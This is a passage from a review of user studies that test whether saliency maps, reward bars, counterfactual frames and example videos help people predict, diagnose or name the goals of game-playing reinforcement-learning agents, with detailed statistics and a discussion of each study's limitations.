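The displays therefore improved people's mental models, judging by their written descriptions, and the evidence is stronger for the bars than for the maps. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. Some of this difference may arise because the bars show the agent's predicted score, which gives people the wording that earns marks.

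Only eight people noticed that the agent greatly overestimated the future penalty for damaging friendly units, and all eight had seen the reward bars. This result is harder to explain away. The agent had made random moves during training that sometimes hit friendly units, and its estimates still included those accidents after the random moves had stopped. There is thin evidence that the saliency maps helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to be destroyed. Of the 15 people who noticed this, ten had seen the maps, compared with the seven or eight expected if the maps made no difference.

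Better descriptions did not lead to better predictions. Anderson and colleagues found no sign that any group improved over the 14 decisions, and accuracy depended mostly on the situation.

| Decisions | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 13 | at least 75% of the control group were right |
| 4 | 77% of all participants were wrong |
| 6, 9, 11 | the control group did best, and the group with both displays did worst |
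| 10, 12 | no group did better than random guessing |

At decision 4, the agent attacked an enemy fort, while most people expected it to deal with a tank that threatened a friend. Around two-thirds of those who predicted the attack correctly had seen the reward bars. At decisions 10 and 12, the agent chose a target that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. Everyone who had seen only the reward bars got decision 10 wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these people needed the saliency maps to realise how much weight the agent gave to its own health.

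Koujalgi and colleagues later reanalysed the predictions with partial credit. In decision 1, for example, the agent valued the four targets at 31, −28, −284 and −313, so predicting the second-best target was a much smaller error than predicting the third. They added up each person's losses over the 14 decisions, measured by rank and by value, and again found no significant difference between the four groups (p = 0.59 for rank, p = 0.87 for value). The earlier lack of a difference was therefore probably not due to scoring predictions as simply right or wrong.

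People could describe the agent better without predicting it better, because knowing that an agent maximises its future score does not tell them whether it expects more from the fort or from the tank. They would need the agent's estimates for the new situation, and they had seen only its estimates for earlier ones. The experiment does not show whether the bars for the current decision would have helped, although bars that show every action's total would reveal the answer. Fourteen decisions may also have been too few for people to learn from, as the researchers point out.

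### Information overload

The group with both displays had 24 bars and as many as 120 saliency maps to look at for a single decision. The agent's Q-values had six parts for each of four possible targets, with one bar for each part. Each bar had five saliency maps, one each for health, tanks, size, friend or enemy, and city or fort.

Anderson and colleagues blame this for the poor predictions at decisions 6, 9 and 11. At decision 6, one person in the control group correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, because its health was lowest. A person who had seen all the displays tried to combine the agent's own health, friend or enemy status and the health of each enemy. Another complained that it was confusing to work out the main factor from the maps and bars.

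The timing data support this interpretation. At every decision, the group with both displays took longer than the control group's time plus the extra time added by the maps alone and by the bars alone. Everyone had twelve minutes for the first decision and eight for each later one, and the group with both displays ran out of time in 17 cases, compared with 10 in the other three groups combined.

The evidence that overload made the predictions worse is weaker. If the displays had no effect, there would still be a one in twelve chance, on any given decision, that the control group would come first and the group with both displays last. Over 14 decisions, this would happen three or more times in about one experiment in ten.

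The pattern also changes under another measure from Koujalgi and colleagues' reanalysis. This measure compares the agent's ranking of the targets with their ranking by a group's votes, and a score of 1 means the two rankings agree.

| Decision | Neither display | Saliency maps | Reward bars | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.685 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.955 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

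By this measure, the group with both displays was last only at decision 11. It came first or tied for first at ten of the 14 decisions, compared with eight for the control group. This measure also has a drawback, because it depends on the order of the votes and very little on how many people were right.

The board game results don't clearly support overload either, because the number of charts alone cannot account for them. The one group that did significantly worse on the first move had seen two charts, and its predictions averaged 15.4 ranks below the network's choice. But people who had seen all three charts were off by only 6.8 ranks, compared with 10.6 for those who had seen none.

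The extra reading time is the most reliable part of the finding, and it is a serious problem for Atari displays. Participants had minutes for each decision, but nobody could read 24 bars while a game is running, so such a display would have to pause the game or summarise the bars. Anderson and colleagues suggest showing explanations on demand, since the control group needed no help with the easy decisions.

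### More favourable results

The most positive recent result also comes from a strategy game. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) explains agents in MicroRTS, where two players gather resources, build units and try to destroy each other. Its display is a graph in which each node is a count, such as the number of the enemy's heavy units, and each arrow shows how strongly one count affects another. In one state, for example, arrows indicate that building a barracks leads to more long-range units, which reduce the number of enemy heavy units. *CausalXRL* estimates the arrows from recorded games, so the graph is a surrogate model.

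Eight experts, each with more than seven years of experience in strategy games, predicted what would happen over the next few steps. They gave 8 correct answers out of 8 with the graph and 4 out of 8 without it. Each expert answered under both conditions, with different questions in each, so a difference in skill between groups can't explain the result.

The study is very small, and the researchers describe it as exploratory. If each expert answered one question in each condition, four experts were right only with the graph and none was right only without it. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance one time in eight.

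The two conditions also differed in more than the graph. Without it, the experts could look back at earlier states and see Shapley values for individual features, but with the graph they could not look back. Some questions were also close to what the graph displays. One question was which of the agent's unit types would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and the graph can have arrows leading directly from the node for those units. A correct answer shows that experts can read the graph and that the graph was right in this case, but it is less clear that they could predict other things about the agent.

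Explanations in words helped people predict an agent's actions in a larger comparison outside Atari. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched an agent whose pattern of behaviour they did not know, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high after an explanation from the proposed method as with no explanation. For example, if half of the predictions were correct without an explanation, 80% would be correct with one. The method's explanations did not differ significantly from those written by human experts.

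The same experiment suggests that a poor explanation can be worse than none. The odds of a correct prediction with the proposed method were four times those with no explanation, but about 14 and 18 times those with two alternative methods of generating text. So people who read the alternative explanations apparently did worse than people who read none. The improvement is also unlikely to have come merely from having a second try, because readers of the weaker explanations had one too.

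Puri and colleagues timed 40 proficient chess players on puzzles, in an experiment Towers describes in his thesis. The players were fastest with SARFA saliency maps, ahead of the blur method, object saliency and no map. But they had to find the best move, not predict an agent's move. SARFA marks the pieces that matter to one particular move, so if that move is the solution, the map works as a hint. The experiment shows that SARFA gives better hints than the other maps, which may be useful in a chess tutor.

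Towers also describes one experiment on Atari, by Wang and others in 2020. People read verbal explanations of a Ms. Pacman agent, rated their satisfaction and predicted the agent's next action. The explanations raised satisfaction, but Towers does not report whether they improved the predictions.

Gyevnar and Towers point out that an agent often takes hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so correctly predicting the next one reveals little about its larger strategy. Researchers can instead ask people to predict the next several actions, or the action the agent rates lowest, but someone might still predict every turn at a junction without noticing that the agent is collecting pellets when it should be avoiding ghosts.

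## Do the displays help people recognise an agent's goal, strategy or flaws?

In several experiments, people answer broader questions than what an agent will do next, such as which of two agents has a flaw, which objects matter most to an agent's strategy, or which reward it learned to maximise. The researchers trained the agents themselves, so they usually know the right answer.

### Agents that read the answer off the screen

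Greydanus and colleagues deliberately trained agents that played well for a bad reason. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame and lit one to mark the action a strong expert agent would most probably take. They trained new agents to copy the expert. The "overfit" agents received the real hints, while the control agents received random values in the same pixels and so had to learn from the game itself. After three million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as people, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The blur maps showed a clear difference between them in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders.

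The team then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched an overfit agent and a control agent play Breakout and answered multiple-choice questions. They then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Video only | Video with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
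| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. But everyone saw the plain video first, so some of the rise could come from seeing the same play again, or from students taking the repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong. A group that watched the plain video twice would have measured this. The totals also don't show how many students changed their minds in each direction. If seven switched to the right answer and none switched away, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in 64, compared with about one time in 11 if ten switched to it and three switched away.

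The written answers suggest that the maps did influence the students' choices. Students generally wrote that they changed their choice after seeing that one agent attended mainly to "the green dots". After the plain video, 67.7% thought the overfit agent relied mainly on the ball, and after the maps, the same share (21 students) named the hint pixels. Only 18 chose the control agent, so at least three noticed that the overfit agent used the hint pixels but did not count this as a weakness.

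Hint pixels are easy to spot with a saliency map because they stay in one place where nothing else happens. Greydanus and colleagues also looked at agents that simply played badly. Several partly trained Ms. Pacman agents seemed to ignore the ghosts and to use the corridors they had cleared to track Ms. Pacman's position. In Enduro, the map marked distant mountains instead of a car the agent needed to avoid. The Ms. Pacman maps led the researchers to check the rewards, and they noticed that the agent received zero, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught it. This discovery was useful, but they did not test their readings of the maps by moving a ghost or a car.

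### An agent that cannot see its own ship

Olson and colleagues wanted a flaw that people could not spot by watching the agent play Space Invaders. An agent blind to half the screen played only in the other half, and one blind to bullets spent most of its time hiding under the barriers, so both flaws were too obvious. Hiding the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were. The researchers finally masked the part of the screen that contains the agent's ship. This agent took 160 million game steps to train, but its average score was almost the same as a normal agent's.

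Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning took part, in two groups of 30:

1. They played Space Invaders for five minutes.
2. They watched each agent play one full game. The researchers told them that one agent had a malfunctioning sensor, and asked which one it was and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.
3. They studied 20 screenshots, ten per agent. Beside each was an altered frame, meant to show when the agent would act differently, and a picture that highlighted the changes. They ticked the objects to which the agent seemed to pay attention.
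4. They saw a chart of their own ticks and answered the two questions from step 2 again.

One group saw counterfactual states that the researchers' network generated. The other group saw the most closely matching real frames from past play in which the agent had acted differently.

| Answer | Generated frames: before | Generated frames: after | Stored frames: before | Stored frames: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
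| Chose the flawed agent | 17 (57%) | 27 (90%) | 19 (63%) | 14 (47%) |
| Chose the normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Couldn't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Identified the specific flaw | 0 | 18 (60%) | 0 | 5 (17%) |

The group with stored frames provides the comparison that the Breakout survey lacked. Its members also had a second look and a chart of their own ticks, but they did no better the second time, so repetition cannot explain the other group's improvement. The paper reports in one place that both kinds of frame significantly improved people's choice of agent, but with stored frames the count fell from 19 to 14, which was not a significant change (p = 0.14). People had a 12.5% chance of guessing both answers correctly, so the 17% who identified the flaw with stored frames is close to what guessing would produce.

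The generated frames helped people recognise the agent's flaw because its ship never moved in any of them. A viewer could notice this over ten screenshots without understanding any single decision. The ship sometimes moved in the stored frames, which hid the flaw.

This success is surprising, because in the later comparison with GANterfactual-RL, frames from Olson and colleagues' method made these two agents take the requested action less than a fifth of the time. Huber and colleagues suggest that the older method reveals blind spots because it is good at leaving irrelevant objects unchanged. GANterfactual-RL, their own method, also leaves the flawed agent's ship unchanged. So the experiment is good evidence that such frames can reveal what an agent ignores, but weaker evidence that they explain why it chose a particular move.

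### Which moments should people see?

Olson and colleagues used the agent's action probabilities to select their screenshots automatically. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, a study of 133 people from an online work platform, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) found that the choice of moments can matter more than what the display adds to them. They trained three Ms. Pacman agents. One learned from the normal score, one received rewards only for power pills, and one received the normal rewards, with a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost ate it.

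Participants watched a video summary of each agent, made up of five moments with ten steps of play before and after each. Half of the participants saw moments picked at random. The other half saw moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that ranks states by how much the choice of action matters and skips those that resemble moments already in the summary. The importance of a state $s$ is the difference between its two highest Q-values:

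$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \operatorname*{second\text{-}highest}_a Q(s,a)$$

An earlier version subtracted the lowest Q-value instead. That did not work well in the Atari game because several joystick positions have the same effect. An agent may never use some of them, so their Q-values can be arbitrarily low.

Within each half, some people also saw green saliency maps over the video, made with the selective form of relevance propagation. In the first of two tasks, participants selected up to three objects that were most important to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right answers and losing points for wrong ones, and described the strategy in their own words. In the second, they compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, earning a bonus for picking the better player.

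| Summary | Object score | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Showing important moments raised the object score both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). It also helped people choose the better agent when there were no maps (p = 0.014). People who saw random moments without maps chose correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

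The maps brought no significant improvement in either task. With random moments, they may even have made people worse at selecting objects. The test for an improvement gave p = 0.965, so a test for a decline would give about 0.035, although the researchers had not planned one. Two results hint at a benefit. With maps, people who saw random moments chose the better agent more often (p = 0.062), and people who saw important moments wrote slightly better descriptions (p = 0.088).

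The descriptions improved mainly because people noticed that the agents relied on the area around Ms. Pacman. All three agents did this, so noticing it could not help anyone tell them apart. Huber and colleagues point out that an agent may not attend to the object it is trained to pursue in the way a person would. For example, the map for an agent rewarded only for power pills can be dark over the power pills.

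The maps were also hard to use. They changed constantly as the video played, and on average people mentioned them in fewer than one in three of the reasons they gave in the first task. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good when its map was spread over many areas, because it seemed to be considering more information, but it had not yet learned what was important. Participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research chose the better agent more often with maps than without, but each group had only four or five such participants.

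### Reward bars and altered frames

Septon and colleagues ran a similar experiment with reward bars instead of saliency maps. After exclusions, 159 people studied three Ms. Pacman agents. They judged which of two rewards, such as power pills and normal pills, the agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent between them.

The bars improved accuracy whether people saw random or important moments (p < 0.001). Seeing important moments helped people without bars (p = 0.002) but made no significant difference to people with them. In a second experiment, with 127 people and a driving simulator, the bars helped again and the choice of moments had no significant effect.

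The bars were unusually well matched to the question, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. They had the same labels as the possible answers, such as "eating normal pill". The researchers had also determined each agent's preferences partly from its Q-values, which the bars show. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the bars, because people with bars saw still images while the others saw videos.

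One agent was much harder to judge because it valued blue ghosts only slightly more than normal pills. The share of people who ranked these two correctly was 31% with bars and important moments, 30% with important moments alone, 20% with bars and random moments, and 12% with random moments alone. There were three possible answers, so no group did better than guessing. Showing important moments instead of random ones seems to have helped more than adding bars.

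The user study of GANterfactual-RL tested altered frames with three other Ms. Pacman agents, one rewarded for the normal score, one for power pills and one for staying alive. All participants saw five important frames per agent and the action the agent chose in each. Two groups could also move a slider that gradually turned the frame into one meant to make the agent choose a different action. Participants then selected the one or two objects they thought were most important to the agent's strategy. They scored a point if they chose the right object and no wrong one. Selecting Ms. Pacman herself did not affect the score.

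| Group | People | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original frames only | 30 | 0.80 |
| With frames from Olson and colleagues' method | 28 | 1.18 |
| With frames from GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

The GANterfactual-RL group did better than both the control group (p = 0.001) and the group with the older method (p = 0.038), even though roughly half of GANterfactual-RL's frames fail to make these agents take the requested action. Picking one of the permitted answers at random would average about 0.3.

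The researchers recruited 30 people for each group, then excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group and none from the control group. One reason for exclusion was never looking at an altered frame, which could not apply to the control group. The exclusions may therefore have removed careless participants from only one group. However, if the seven had scored the same as the control group on average, the GANterfactual-RL group's score would still have been about 1.45.

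People who understood the agents' strategies better were no better at choosing an agent for a task. When asked which of two agents would score more points or survive longer, the three groups did not differ significantly. Huber and colleagues explain that choosing correctly also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can score many points from blue ghosts even if it dies sooner, but people often assume that the agent that survives longer will score more.

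In the same paper's comparison of the three Ms. Pacman studies, people reached 37% of the maximum score with saliency maps, about half with altered frames and 60% with reward bars. These figures are not a valid ranking of the displays, because the questions and scoring differed between studies.

### Which reward is the agent after?

Goal identification asks people to name the reward an agent was trained to maximise. Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different rewards:

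| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each energy pill and each blue ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

In the study, 100 people from an online platform saw single moments from the game, each with one of four kinds of explanation. One was a video of what the agent did after a similar moment in the past. Another was a chart and written summary of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The other two were a SARFA saliency map, which marks what influenced the choice of action, and a sentence naming the agent's next action. Each person answered four questions with each kind of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind.

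| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 right |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment | 53.0% | 44 |
| Forecast rewards | 34.9% | 9 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 8 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 5 |
| Guessing | 25% | about 5 |

People did better than guessing on all four goals only when they saw the videos. With 400 answers, the standard error for guessing is about 2 percentage points, so chance could account for the results of the last two explanations.

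The videos worked best for the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts (69.3%) and worst for the one that ate dots (40.5%). People mistook the dot-eater for the pill-and-ghost agent slightly more often than they identified it correctly. The two look alike in a short clip, since a path to an energy pill is usually lined with dots. People also often confused the agent trying to lose a life with one hunting ghosts, perhaps because both move towards ghosts.

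The experiment does not show how much the search for a similar moment contributed, because no one watched a plain clip of the agent continuing from the moment in question. A few seconds of such a clip might have been just as informative, and would be easier to provide.

The forecasts helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, whose goal people identified 50.5% of the time. Accuracy on the other three averaged about 30%. Losing a life is the only one of the four goals with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. Someone who used only the sign and guessed on the rest would get all of those questions right and a third of the others, or 50% overall. Participants scored 34.9% overall, so many must have missed the minus sign. To tell the other three goals apart, people had to work out what pattern of rewards each would produce. Survival, for example, should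 give a fairly even row of bars, and hunting pills and ghosts should give occasional peaks.

With the sentence naming the next action, people identified the survival agent's goal correctly 46.5% of the time, but this score may overstate how much the sentence helped. They chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers (36%) across all agents, and that preference alone would make them right about 36% of the time for the survival agent. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than trying to die.

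With SARFA, the most popular answer was wrong for every agent:

| Actual goal | Most popular answer with SARFA |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | Eat energy pills and ghosts |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | Survive |
| Survive | Eat energy pills and ghosts |
| Lose a life | Eat dots |

Towers and colleagues argue that a saliency map can reveal a goal only if the network uses the features that people associate with that goal. If the map highlights the dots, a person may conclude that the agent's goal is to eat them, but the network may be using them as landmarks, as the earlier Ms. Pacman agents seemed to use cleared corridors. Many people can then make the same mistake. SARFA also explains only one action at a time. Two agents may turn away from a ghost for the same immediate reason, even though one agent's goal is to stay alive and the other's is to keep eating dots.

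The evidence that the maps misled people is less clear than the evidence that they did not help. If everyone had guessed at random, the most popular answer would still have been wrong for all four agents about a third of the time. The strongest evidence that they misled people is for the agent trying to lose a life, where 37 of 100 people answered "eat dots" and no other answer got more than 25.

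Towers and colleagues list several limitations. Some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and clearer descriptions might have raised the scores. Participants answered only four questions per explanation, so a single mistake greatly affects a person's score. The survey had no attention checks after the introductory questions. The agents also sometimes made moves that did not suit their goals, which could have led a careful viewer to the wrong answer.

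### Confidence and satisfaction

People also rated their confidence in each answer and, after each set of four questions, how well they had understood the explanation. The table combines "confident" with "very confident" answers, and "unconfident" with "very unconfident" ones.

| Explanation | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Correct when unconfident | Understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
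| Video of a similar moment | 68% | 57% | 38% | 3.56 |
| Forecast rewards | 45% | 37% | 35% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 55% | 28% | 33% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 47% | 24% | 18% | 3.23 |

Overall, people were confident in 54% of their answers, and only 38% of those were correct. With the videos, confident answers were more accurate than unconfident ones, but with the forecasts the two were about equally accurate. With the sentences, confident answers were slightly less accurate, though only 51 answers were unconfident. Confident answers based on SARFA maps were no more accurate than guesses.

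The ratings would also have been a poor way to choose between the explanations. People felt they understood the sentences almost as well as the videos, although they were right far less often with the sentences. A sentence such as "the agent will go left" is easy to understand, but it doesn't include the agent's reason for going there. The forecasts were rated lowest on every question, even though they came second in accuracy.

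Towers and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.325) between a person's total answering time and their accuracy. They also found that no personal characteristic, including prior knowledge of AI or of Ms. Pacman, predicted accuracy well.

Ratings were unreliable in the earlier studies too, though not always because people were too positive. In the Space Invaders experiment, all 60 participants said the explanations were useful, including the group that did no better after seeing them. People who saw GANterfactual-RL's altered frames understood the agents better than the control group but were less satisfied, and some complained about visual errors in the frames. Septon and colleagues found that reward bars improved accuracy but did not make people more confident or satisfied than video summaries did.

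The three Ms. Pacman studies of altered frames, reward bars and goal identification agree that ratings are a weak guide to performance. Towers and colleagues describe them as agreeing that people perform poorly despite high confidence, but poor performance is not a general finding, because reward bars and altered frames clearly improved people's answers.

### Why a planted flaw is easier to find than a goal

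| Task | Guessing | Without the explanation | Best result with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the sounder of two Breakout agents | 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Choose the flawed Space Invaders agent | 50% | 57% | 90% |
| Identify that agent and its blind spot | 12.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Name the object most important to a Ms. Pacman agent | about 10% | 27% | 55% |
| Name a Ms. Pacman agent's goal from four options | 25% | not tested | 53.0% |

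The guessing rates assume that people always choose an answer, although the first two tasks also allowed "can't tell". Guessing explains part of the difference between finding the flawed agent and naming a goal, but not all of it. If people either know the answer or guess evenly among the options, a score of 90% with two options means that 80% knew, and a score of 53.0% with four options means that about 37% did. The studies used different games and displays, so the comparison is rough.

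The planted flaws were easier to recognise partly because people had help. In the Space Invaders experiment, they knew that one agent had a fault, could compare it with a normal agent, and had a list of four possible blind spots. The flaws also involved the agent's use of its input, which saliency maps and altered frames are designed to show. Hint pixels and a missing ship affect the agent throughout the game, so many frames contain the same clue. No single frame shows an agent's goal, and agents with different goals often make the same move.

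A developer inspecting a new agent does not know whether it has a flaw or what kind to look for. In both flaw experiments, however, one of the two agents was always faulty, so the experiments did not measure how often a display leads people to see a flaw when neither agent has one.
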